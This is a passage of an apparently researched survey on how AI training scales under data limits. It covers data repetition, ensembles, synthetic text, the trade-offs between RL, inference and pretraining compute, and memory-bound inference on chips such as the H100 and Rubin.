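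*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the size of the effect from a chart by Abnar and colleagues. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times that of a dense model when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is active. The essay multiplies the sixfold factor by 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta reported for Llama 3, to get 240 tokens per active parameter. With the same compute, the amount of text needed rises only by the square root of the factor, or about 2.4 times for the sparser model, because the number of active parameters falls as the number of tokens rises.

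With *r* tokens per active parameter, the budget that uses up a stock of D tokens is 6D²/r:

| Tokens per active parameter | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.0 × 10^29 |
| 40 (Llama 3) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| 100 (fivefold overtraining) | 6.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^28 |
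| 240 (very sparse model) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 |

According to the essay, a 2026 cluster could support a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 240 tokens per parameter, that run would need 400 trillion tokens. The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but its estimate of the size is weak, because Abnar and colleagues illustrate their main results at 10^20 FLOP, 40 million times less than such a run, and the figure of 240 combines ratios from different datasets.

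A developer who is short of text can also train a less sparse model, which needs less text but more compute. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that memorisation improves with more parameters, while reasoning is best near 20 tokens per parameter and gets worse when the ratio falls too low. With limited data, less sparse models kept more of their reasoning ability.

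### What repetition buys

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes over the same text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be worth as much as U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass:

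D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15

Each further pass is worth less than the one before, and the total can never exceed 16 times the unique text.

| Passes | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

In the previous section's example, a developer with 36 trillion tokens received ten times the compute, and the best run would then use 110 trillion tokens. Three passes over the original text are equivalent to about 103 trillion new tokens, so repetition removes nearly all of the shortage. With a hundred times the compute, the best run would use about 340 trillion tokens. Matching that would take 13 passes, many of which would add little. With a thousand times the compute, the best run would use over 1,000 trillion tokens, which no number of passes over 36 trillion tokens can match.

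The formula leaves out memorisation, so it predicts that another pass over the data never hurts. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise after too many passes, but they left most of those runs out of the fit and expected better regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) to prevent the rise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model (N) relative to the amount of unique text (U). Its simplest form is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant.

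Muennighoff's group recommends putting most extra compute into more passes and less into a larger model. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule prescribes had a lower loss than one of the prescribed size. Lovelace's group instead recommends larger models and fewer passes. They trained the model that each group's rule recommends for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Theirs, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7. The model recommended by Muennighoff's rule, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, reached 19.3. Lovelace's rule did better in this direct comparison, but the test used nearly 500 times less compute than the one by Muennighoff's group, so the best balance for a large run remains open.

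### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens to measure how low the loss can go when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. For each model size, they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes memorising harder. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the group's largest models was 3.2.

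They also trained ensembles, which are sets of models that start from different random parameters and whose predictions are averaged. One theory of why this helps is that each model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models learn different ones. For each method that kept improving, the group fitted a curve and estimated the asymptote, the loss it would approach with unlimited compute:

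| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembles |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the limit a single model approaches as it grows. Large ensembles did better when each model was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay, which made it memorise more. The group estimates that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text as ensembling to reach a loss of 3.17. The estimate depends on two extrapolations, one to infinitely many models and one to infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor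 of 3.75.

If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the group's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar ratio with 100 million tokens, where the lowest loss took about 7,000 times the compute of the best single pass.

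An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues therefore generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. This method, called distillation, gave a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. Most of the extra compute can therefore be limited to training.

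The gains carried over to mathematics. Eight models that continued training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The group describes this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of that saving comes from better settings. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used its original developers' settings, and when the group trained on 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score by about four points.

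### How far the small experiments carry

Several groups extended this research in 2026. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed that with fixed settings and 100 million tokens, the best achievable loss stops falling at around 10^19 FLOP and then rises. When they increased weight decay along with model size and the number of passes, and added ensembles, the loss kept falling up to 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget they tried. There, the loss was more than 0.15 below the older method's best result.

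Their rule for when a second model is worth training makes ensembles look less useful for the largest developers. The threshold is about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. Below it, larger models and more passes over the data are a better use of compute. For 100 million tokens the threshold is 2 × 10^19 FLOP, but for 36 trillion it is about 8 × 10^29, some 1,600 times the budget in the earlier worked example. The second figure is only a rough indication, because the group fitted the rule to datasets of at most 400 million tokens.

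The extra compute has uses besides ensembles. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much data. *q0* (2026) looks for ways to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute, because training every member separately takes too much in pretraining. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies a competing method, in which a model trains on other material before it sees natural language.

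Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more than smaller ones, an effect the Chinchilla formula can't represent. The previous section's figures for large models trained on a fixed amount of text are therefore probably too optimistic.

Training time can also become a limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) tested different batch sizes, meaning the amount of text a model processes before each update of its parameters. Small batches make the updates noisier, which seems to discourage memorising. With smaller batches and other changes, such as joining documents in new combinations on every pass, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes over a billion tokens instead of 8. But small batches require many more updates, which have to run one after another, and more chips can speed up each update only to some extent. Min extrapolates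 that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion unique tokens this way would take over 20 years.

How well these results apply to the largest training runs depends partly on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Kim's largest models had seven parameters for every token, while a compute-optimal model has about one for every 20 tokens. Memorising is a much smaller problem at the compute-optimal ratio, so strong weight decay and ensembles should help less until developers train models that are very large for the text available. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, while Qwen 3's training set was over 20,000 times larger. They expect the data saving to persist at larger scales, though they describe the fits behind this as noisy.

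The result for four passes is better supported, because Muennighoff's comparison used up to 178 billion unique tokens, though the largest current datasets are 200 times larger. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that very large datasets already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so a second pass may add less than it does with a small dataset.

### Synthetic and rewritten text

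Developers can also have models write the training text. The simplest way is to let a model generate passages without a prompt, as Kim and colleagues did for distillation. In rewriting, the model restates an existing document, for example as a textbook passage or as questions and answers, so the facts come from the original and only the wording is new. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can also check the model's answers and keep only the correct ones. The check adds information that the model did not have. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained only on machine-generated geometry problems.

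Language models can already produce text in the quantities needed for training. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. But a model's output is a distorted sample of what it learned. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2023) in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, a problem known as model collapse.

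Sampling alone can cause some of this loss, and rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears on average once in a dataset of a given size. If a model learns that frequency perfectly and writes a new dataset of the same size, there is a 37% chance that the phrase won't appear in it. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn the phrase, and no later model can bring it back.

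The remedy is to keep human text in the mixture, so that every new model can relearn what its predecessor left out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reported that this avoids collapse, though Kim and colleagues object that the 2024 comparisons matched neither compute nor data. In Kim's own test, a 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on that text together with the 200 million tokens of human text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, the asymptote for single models, and clearly outperformed the first model. It had no other source of information, so the extra training must have extracted more from the same human text. However, the test covers only one generation, and collapse builds up over several.

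In 2024 Epoch AI judged that synthetic text had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Ding and Wang (2026) argue more generally in *Grounded Scaling* that models can produce any amount of text, so the scarce resource is outside confirmation that a text is true. Their argument fits the success of synthetic text in fields where programs can check answers. But *Grounded Scaling* is a position paper without experiments, and Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, whose trading platforms are the kind of source they recommend.

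### Quality, coverage and algorithmic progress

Repetition makes strict filtering more attractive. By Muennighoff's formula, four passes over the best tenth of the web are equivalent to one pass over 37% of it, and the average quality is higher. Min cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on a dataset ten times larger with the same compute, given suitable weight decay. Villalobos and colleagues were less hopeful about selecting data. In one study they cite, pruning a dataset helped less than tripling its size, and in another the gain was equivalent to about 20% more data. Muennighoff and colleagues found filtering useful mainly for noisy datasets, where there is more to remove.

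Strict filtering reduces coverage of rare facts. A fact that appears once per 100 billion tokens appears 360 times in a dataset of 36 trillion, in many different contexts. If the developer keeps a tenth of the text, and the filter treats this fact like any other, 36 mentions remain. Training on the filtered text ten times brings the count back to 360, but only by repeating the same 36 passages. Adding a different kind of text can work better than repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing missing text with Python code could double the effective amount of data, even though they tested the models only on natural language.

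Researchers can easily mistake better data for better algorithms. Suppose filtering makes each token worth two ordinary ones. A run on the filtered data then reaches the same loss as a run on unfiltered data with twice the tokens and twice the compute. A researcher who compares only compute and results will record a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

Researchers disagree about how much of the measured progress comes from better data. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3. At that rate, doubling the value of each token would account for nine months of progress. Villalobos and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more efficient use of data but say the share is unknown. Data can't explain all of it, because mixtures of experts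 and Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data also save compute on an unchanged dataset. To measure data's share, researchers would have to train old methods on new data and new methods on old data, adjusting the settings for each combination.

Those adjustments matter, as Xu and colleagues found when they compared two training methods on 100 million tokens. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for models that predict the next token. With strong weight decay for both, the losses fell to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction, so most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the next-token models.

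Data efficiency and compute efficiency can also move in opposite directions. Kim's ensembles need several times less text but far more arithmetic, so they would score worse on a measure based on compute.

### Where data is already scarce

The total amount of text is a poor guide to how much is available for a particular skill. According to Lovelace and colleagues, the shortage is already severe in mathematics, code and languages with little written material. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less available text than a large model needs. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a well-known multilingual web collection holds only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering.

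The small experiments apply directly to these fields, because 100 million tokens is the real size of the dataset. By Baron's rule, a second model is worth training there once the budget passes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of that speed it would do this much computation in about 15 hours. A developer of a Basque model can therefore use thousands of times the usual compute on each token, which no one could do with the whole web.

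## How far can reinforcement learning and inference compute replace pretraining compute?

After pretraining, a developer can use compute on a language model in two more ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In inference scaling, the parameters stay fixed, and the model writes more reasoning before it answers or writes several answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress increasingly comes from such techniques, though more pretraining compute still helps.

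RL works best on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In a common method, the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the program gives one point to each correct answer. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that answers correctly often enough for some of the 16 answers to be right. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of 16.

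In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate each token and another 6N to train on it. A 10,000-token answer receives a single grade for all this computation, whereas pretraining compares the model's prediction with the real text at every token.

### The lifetime cost of a model

A model that trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for its users needs roughly this many FLOP over its lifetime:

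6ND + 2NT

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size that minimises this sum at a given loss. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. By the original Chinchilla constants, which the group used, a model with 7 billion parameters can match it by training on about twice as much text:

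| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.61 trillion | 4.7 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 9.9 × 10^22 |
| 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^22 |

The smaller model saves about a sixth of the total. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the same choice saves over a quarter, because training then needs less text and serving makes up more of the total. Heavier use favours smaller models even more. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model when serving 10 trillion tokens, Sardana's group recommends training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

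A comparison at the margin shows how far to go. At the lowest total, the ratio of serving compute to training compute is

2NT / 6ND = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β) − 1

If the model has no users, the left side is zero and the formula gives Chinchilla's split. If serving takes as much compute as training, the developer should shrink the model until 1% more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as 1% more text.

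The group trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the amount of text grew, but formulas fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further text. Training a small model on extreme amounts of text therefore saves less than the Chinchilla formula predicts.

Counting FLOP also understates the cost of serving a model. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, because memory access slows them down. At 2 trillion tokens served, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that needs the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

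Developers seem to choose smaller models for this reason. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that model size relative to Chinchilla's optimum halves about every 15 months. Inference scaling strengthens the incentive because it uses more tokens per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute for repeated sampling in the choice of model size and finds that the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

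### The case for equal budgets

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. Suppose a company spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and that ten times as much training compute would let it provide the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. It would then spend 10 units on each, and its total would fall from 101 to 20.

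Training and inference compute need not trade off one to one. If it takes β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training compute to save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α+β). When one order of magnitude of training saves two of inference, training should get two-thirds of the compute. For one to get ten times as much compute as the other, α would have to be ten times β or a tenth of it, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of such extreme rates. A rough estimate for OpenAI also puts the two amounts close together. In 2024 it was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, each taking about a third as much compute as a training token. That is equivalent to training on 12 trillion tokens, and a large model at the time was trained on around 10 trillion.

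The argument assumes that the company can forecast demand and still has room to trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade-off often works only over a few orders of magnitude. If a company has already made its model as small as it can, inference may take most of the budget because more training would not reduce inference compute any further.

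### Measured exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far several techniques can trade training compute against inference compute at constant performance. They counted only trades in which saving each additional order of magnitude of one required less than six additional orders of magnitude of the other.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
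|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Searching ahead in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checks | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checks | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The first two techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute, and sampling does the reverse. Techniques can interfere with one another, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude of compute in most cases.

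These measurements predate reasoning models, which learn through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2026, Ruiloba Portilla compared models from different developers. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts imply about 1.2. The ratio of inference compute may be lower, since models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token. The groups may also differ in age and training methods, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

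His comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b is cleaner, because OpenAI released both models on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more per token. These estimates are rough, because each model was tested at only three settings, but they suggest that on the hardest tasks, extra inference is a poor replacement for training. Scores in the wider comparison also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, though newer models generally kept improving for longer.

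A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore doubts, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), that inference compute can keep growing as training compute did. In the forum discussion of the essay, he notes that a thousandfold increase would raise a subscription from about $1 a day to $1,000 a day.

Falling prices weaken this objection, though it isn't clear by how much. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a composite benchmark falls 73-fold a year at the median. Much of that decline comes from better models that need less compute for the same score, so it doesn't mean a thousand times as many tokens from the best model will soon be affordable. Ord allows for efficiency gains of only about threefold a year.

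### Many attempts and long reasoning

Repeated sampling is most useful when a program can check whether an answer is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1−p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 460 attempts give 99%. The real gain is often smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

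A small error rate in the checker can undo most of the benefit of generating many answers. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps the first answer it accepts. If 1% of the model's answers are correct, there are 99 wrong answers for every correct one, so about one wrong answer passes for each correct one. About half of the answers kept are then wrong, and allowing more attempts doesn't lower that share. For an essay or a business plan, where no program can reliably tell good from bad, generating a thousand versions mostly shifts the work to whoever has to choose among them.

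Villalobos and Atkinson expected the amount of training compute that inference compute can replace to depend on the task. When answers are easy to check, five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute could save three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, but they had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. For tasks that need sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts, two or three orders of magnitude more inference compute could save about two of training compute. For most other language tasks, the saving was about one order of magnitude. They excluded tasks that need particular facts, which a model can't work out by thinking longer if it never learned them.

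Separate attempts can run at the same time on different chips, but a single chain of thought has to run in order because each step uses the ones before it. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning take nearly three hours, however many chips are available. A long chain can solve problems that no short attempt would, but only if the model can notice its errors and keep to the task, which RL trains it to do. In one of Ord's examples, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which the model could use well only after RL.

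### How reinforcement learning scales

The most careful public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on another 1,000 from the same collection. The study took over 400,000 chip-hours. They described the pass rate R after C units of RL compute with an S-shaped curve:

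R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For ScaleRL, the paper's own combination of methods, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the result at 100,000 chip-hours.

B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain, and further compute adds very little. The ceiling therefore matters most for a large budget. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set-up. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a method that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. Many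 other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher performance ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests RL and pretraining are complements, since the same RL compute yielded more with a stronger starting model.

Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from RL took about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Such a slow rise would correspond to a B of only about 0.3 in the formula that Khatri and colleagues use. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Khatri's group trained one model on a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI's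 curve spans two models and probably different tasks.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he equates with 1,000 times more inference and 1,000,000 times more RL. Small errors in these ratios greatly change the RL estimate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates a tenfold increase in inference with between half an order of magnitude and one order of magnitude more pretraining. With that range, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 10,000 and 100,000,000 times more RL.

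Ord's argument about cost is more robust. The first RL runs used so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. If RL rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this parity in July 2025, and Ord expected other developers to reach it soon.

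Some commenters in the discussion accept the slow scaling but dispute what follows from it. One argues that RL raises the level at which inference scaling stops helping, so it gives models abilities that no amount of extra inference on the old model could provide. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but says that users still have to pay for it. Another reply is that RL can teach skills that natural text doesn't contain, so developers might spend most of their compute on it even if pretraining takes less compute to improve everything else.

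A third commenter questions Ord's explanation that RL scales slowly because it gets very little information per FLOP. Low but constant information per FLOP would raise the compute needed for every gain without changing the slope of the curve. The slope changes only if RL becomes less efficient as it proceeds, which might happen, for example, because answers get longer. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answers grew steadily from 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. The commenter expects better tasks to improve the slope and guesses that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL.

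### New abilities or existing ones?

Reinforcement learning can replace pretraining only to the extent that it teaches a model something new. It might instead make the model more reliable at what it can already do, in which case pretraining sets the limit.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes two experiments from 2025 that support this second view. In the first, researchers compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. In the second, known as s1, training a model on only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning made it about as good as models that had gone through RL, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability before this training.

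A simple example shows how RL can have this effect. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 93% average chance of success, and the trained one has 50%. The trained model is still better for most users, because they can't check 100 answers. A high pass@k can also partly reflect lucky guesses, so it may overstate the original model's ability.

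Some evidence suggests that RL can teach a model new strategies. In ProRL, a study cited by Khatri and colleagues, about 2,000 steps of RL led a small model to solution strategies that its original version reportedly lacked. The pass@k comparison covered only 150 to 450 steps, though the number of attempts the original model needed to catch up tended to fall with more training. Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps in their longest run, but they measured the average pass rate, which rises whether a model learns new strategies or becomes more reliable. AlphaZero learned through RL alone, but language models have a far larger space of possible answers than a board game does and rarely succeed by chance, so they depend much more on what they learned before RL.

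### Tasks and checkers as an input

RL needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always, and a reliable way to grade its attempts. Training uses up these tasks, because a task stops being informative once the model has mastered it. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling on performance. Their standard set-up used 48 problems per step, so 7,400 steps would go through the problem collection about seven times. Their longest run used larger batches.

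Tasks can easily cost more than the compute used to train on them. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the 100,000-hour run costs $300,000, or less than $6 for each problem in the collection. A new specialist-written problem that is hard enough for a strong model and has a dependable checker probably costs much more. While RL runs were small, developers could improve results more cheaply with compute than with new tasks. The commenter who questioned Ord's explanation expects spending on tasks and data to catch up with spending on compute as the runs grow.

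The supply of checkable problems varies greatly between fields. In programming and formal mathematics, one problem can often serve as a template for many others. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted in 2023 that many economically important tasks would be as easy to check. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also need an environment that responds correctly. Ding and Wang calculate that if a website or business system responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, even a perfect agent completes a six-step task in only 53% of attempts. RL would then penalise the agent for failures it didn't cause. An unreliable checker can also reward wrong answers.

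When checking answers requires physical experiments, time may be a tighter limit than money. If each round of answers needs a day-long laboratory experiment, and every update has to wait for the results, 7,400 updates take 20 years. Khatri's group let the model generate answers up to eight updates ahead. Doing that here would cut the time to about two and a half years, and adding chips would not reduce it further.

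## When does memory rather than arithmetic limit a chip?

Memory limits a chip when fetching numbers takes longer than doing arithmetic on them. In most AI accelerators, the model's parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and the chip has to fetch them every time it needs them. If a calculation uses each parameter hundreds of times per fetch, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and memory speed hardly matters. If it uses each parameter only once, the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time. A language model reuses its parameters heavily while it trains or processes a prompt, but very little while it writes an answer.

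### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of FLOP a program performs per byte it moves from memory. On a chip with a peak speed of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of W bytes per second, the program can't run faster than

speed = min(P, W × I)

Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of speed against intensity rises until I = P/W and then runs flat. Only more bandwidth would speed up a program below that point, and only faster arithmetic would speed up one above it.

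For the H100, NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, the listed speed applies only with sparsity, a mode that skips parameters set to zero, and ordinary calculations run at half that rate. The crossover is therefore 989.5/3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. For Rubin, its newest accelerator, NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s and separate peak speeds for each number format:

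| Chip and number format | Peak speed without sparsity, trillion FLOP/s | Crossover, FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 591 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 911 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 1,823 |

Rubin's crossover is lower than the H100's for 16-bit numbers and higher for 8-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis explains that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. In January 2026, NVIDIA changed Rubin's bandwidth from the launch figure to 22 TB/s (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*), which would put the 8-bit crossover at 795.

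### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

For example, Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each. A user sends a 2,000-token prompt to the model, running on a single H100, and gets a 500-token answer. Prefill takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP, or 32 milliseconds at peak speed. Fetching the parameters from memory takes 4.8 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits prefill.

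In decode, each token needs only 16 billion FLOP, which the chip could do in 0.016 milliseconds. But the chip has to fetch all 16 GB again for every token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. It can therefore generate at most about 209 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. Generating the answer takes about 2.4 seconds, roughly 75 times as long as processing the prompt, even though it needs only a quarter of the arithmetic.

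Memory can limit prefill too. If the chip handles one prompt at a time, a prompt of fewer than about 300 tokens falls below the H100's crossover. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) found in its inference case study that memory limited every matrix multiplication on an H100, in both prefill and decode.

Splitting a model over several chips adds their bandwidths together, so eight H100s could in principle generate an answer eight times as fast as one. But the chips have to exchange results in every layer, which also takes time. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled decoding on current and hypothetical hardware in *LIMINAL* and concluded that going well beyond 10,000 tokens a second will take new algorithms as well as better chips.

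### Serving many requests together

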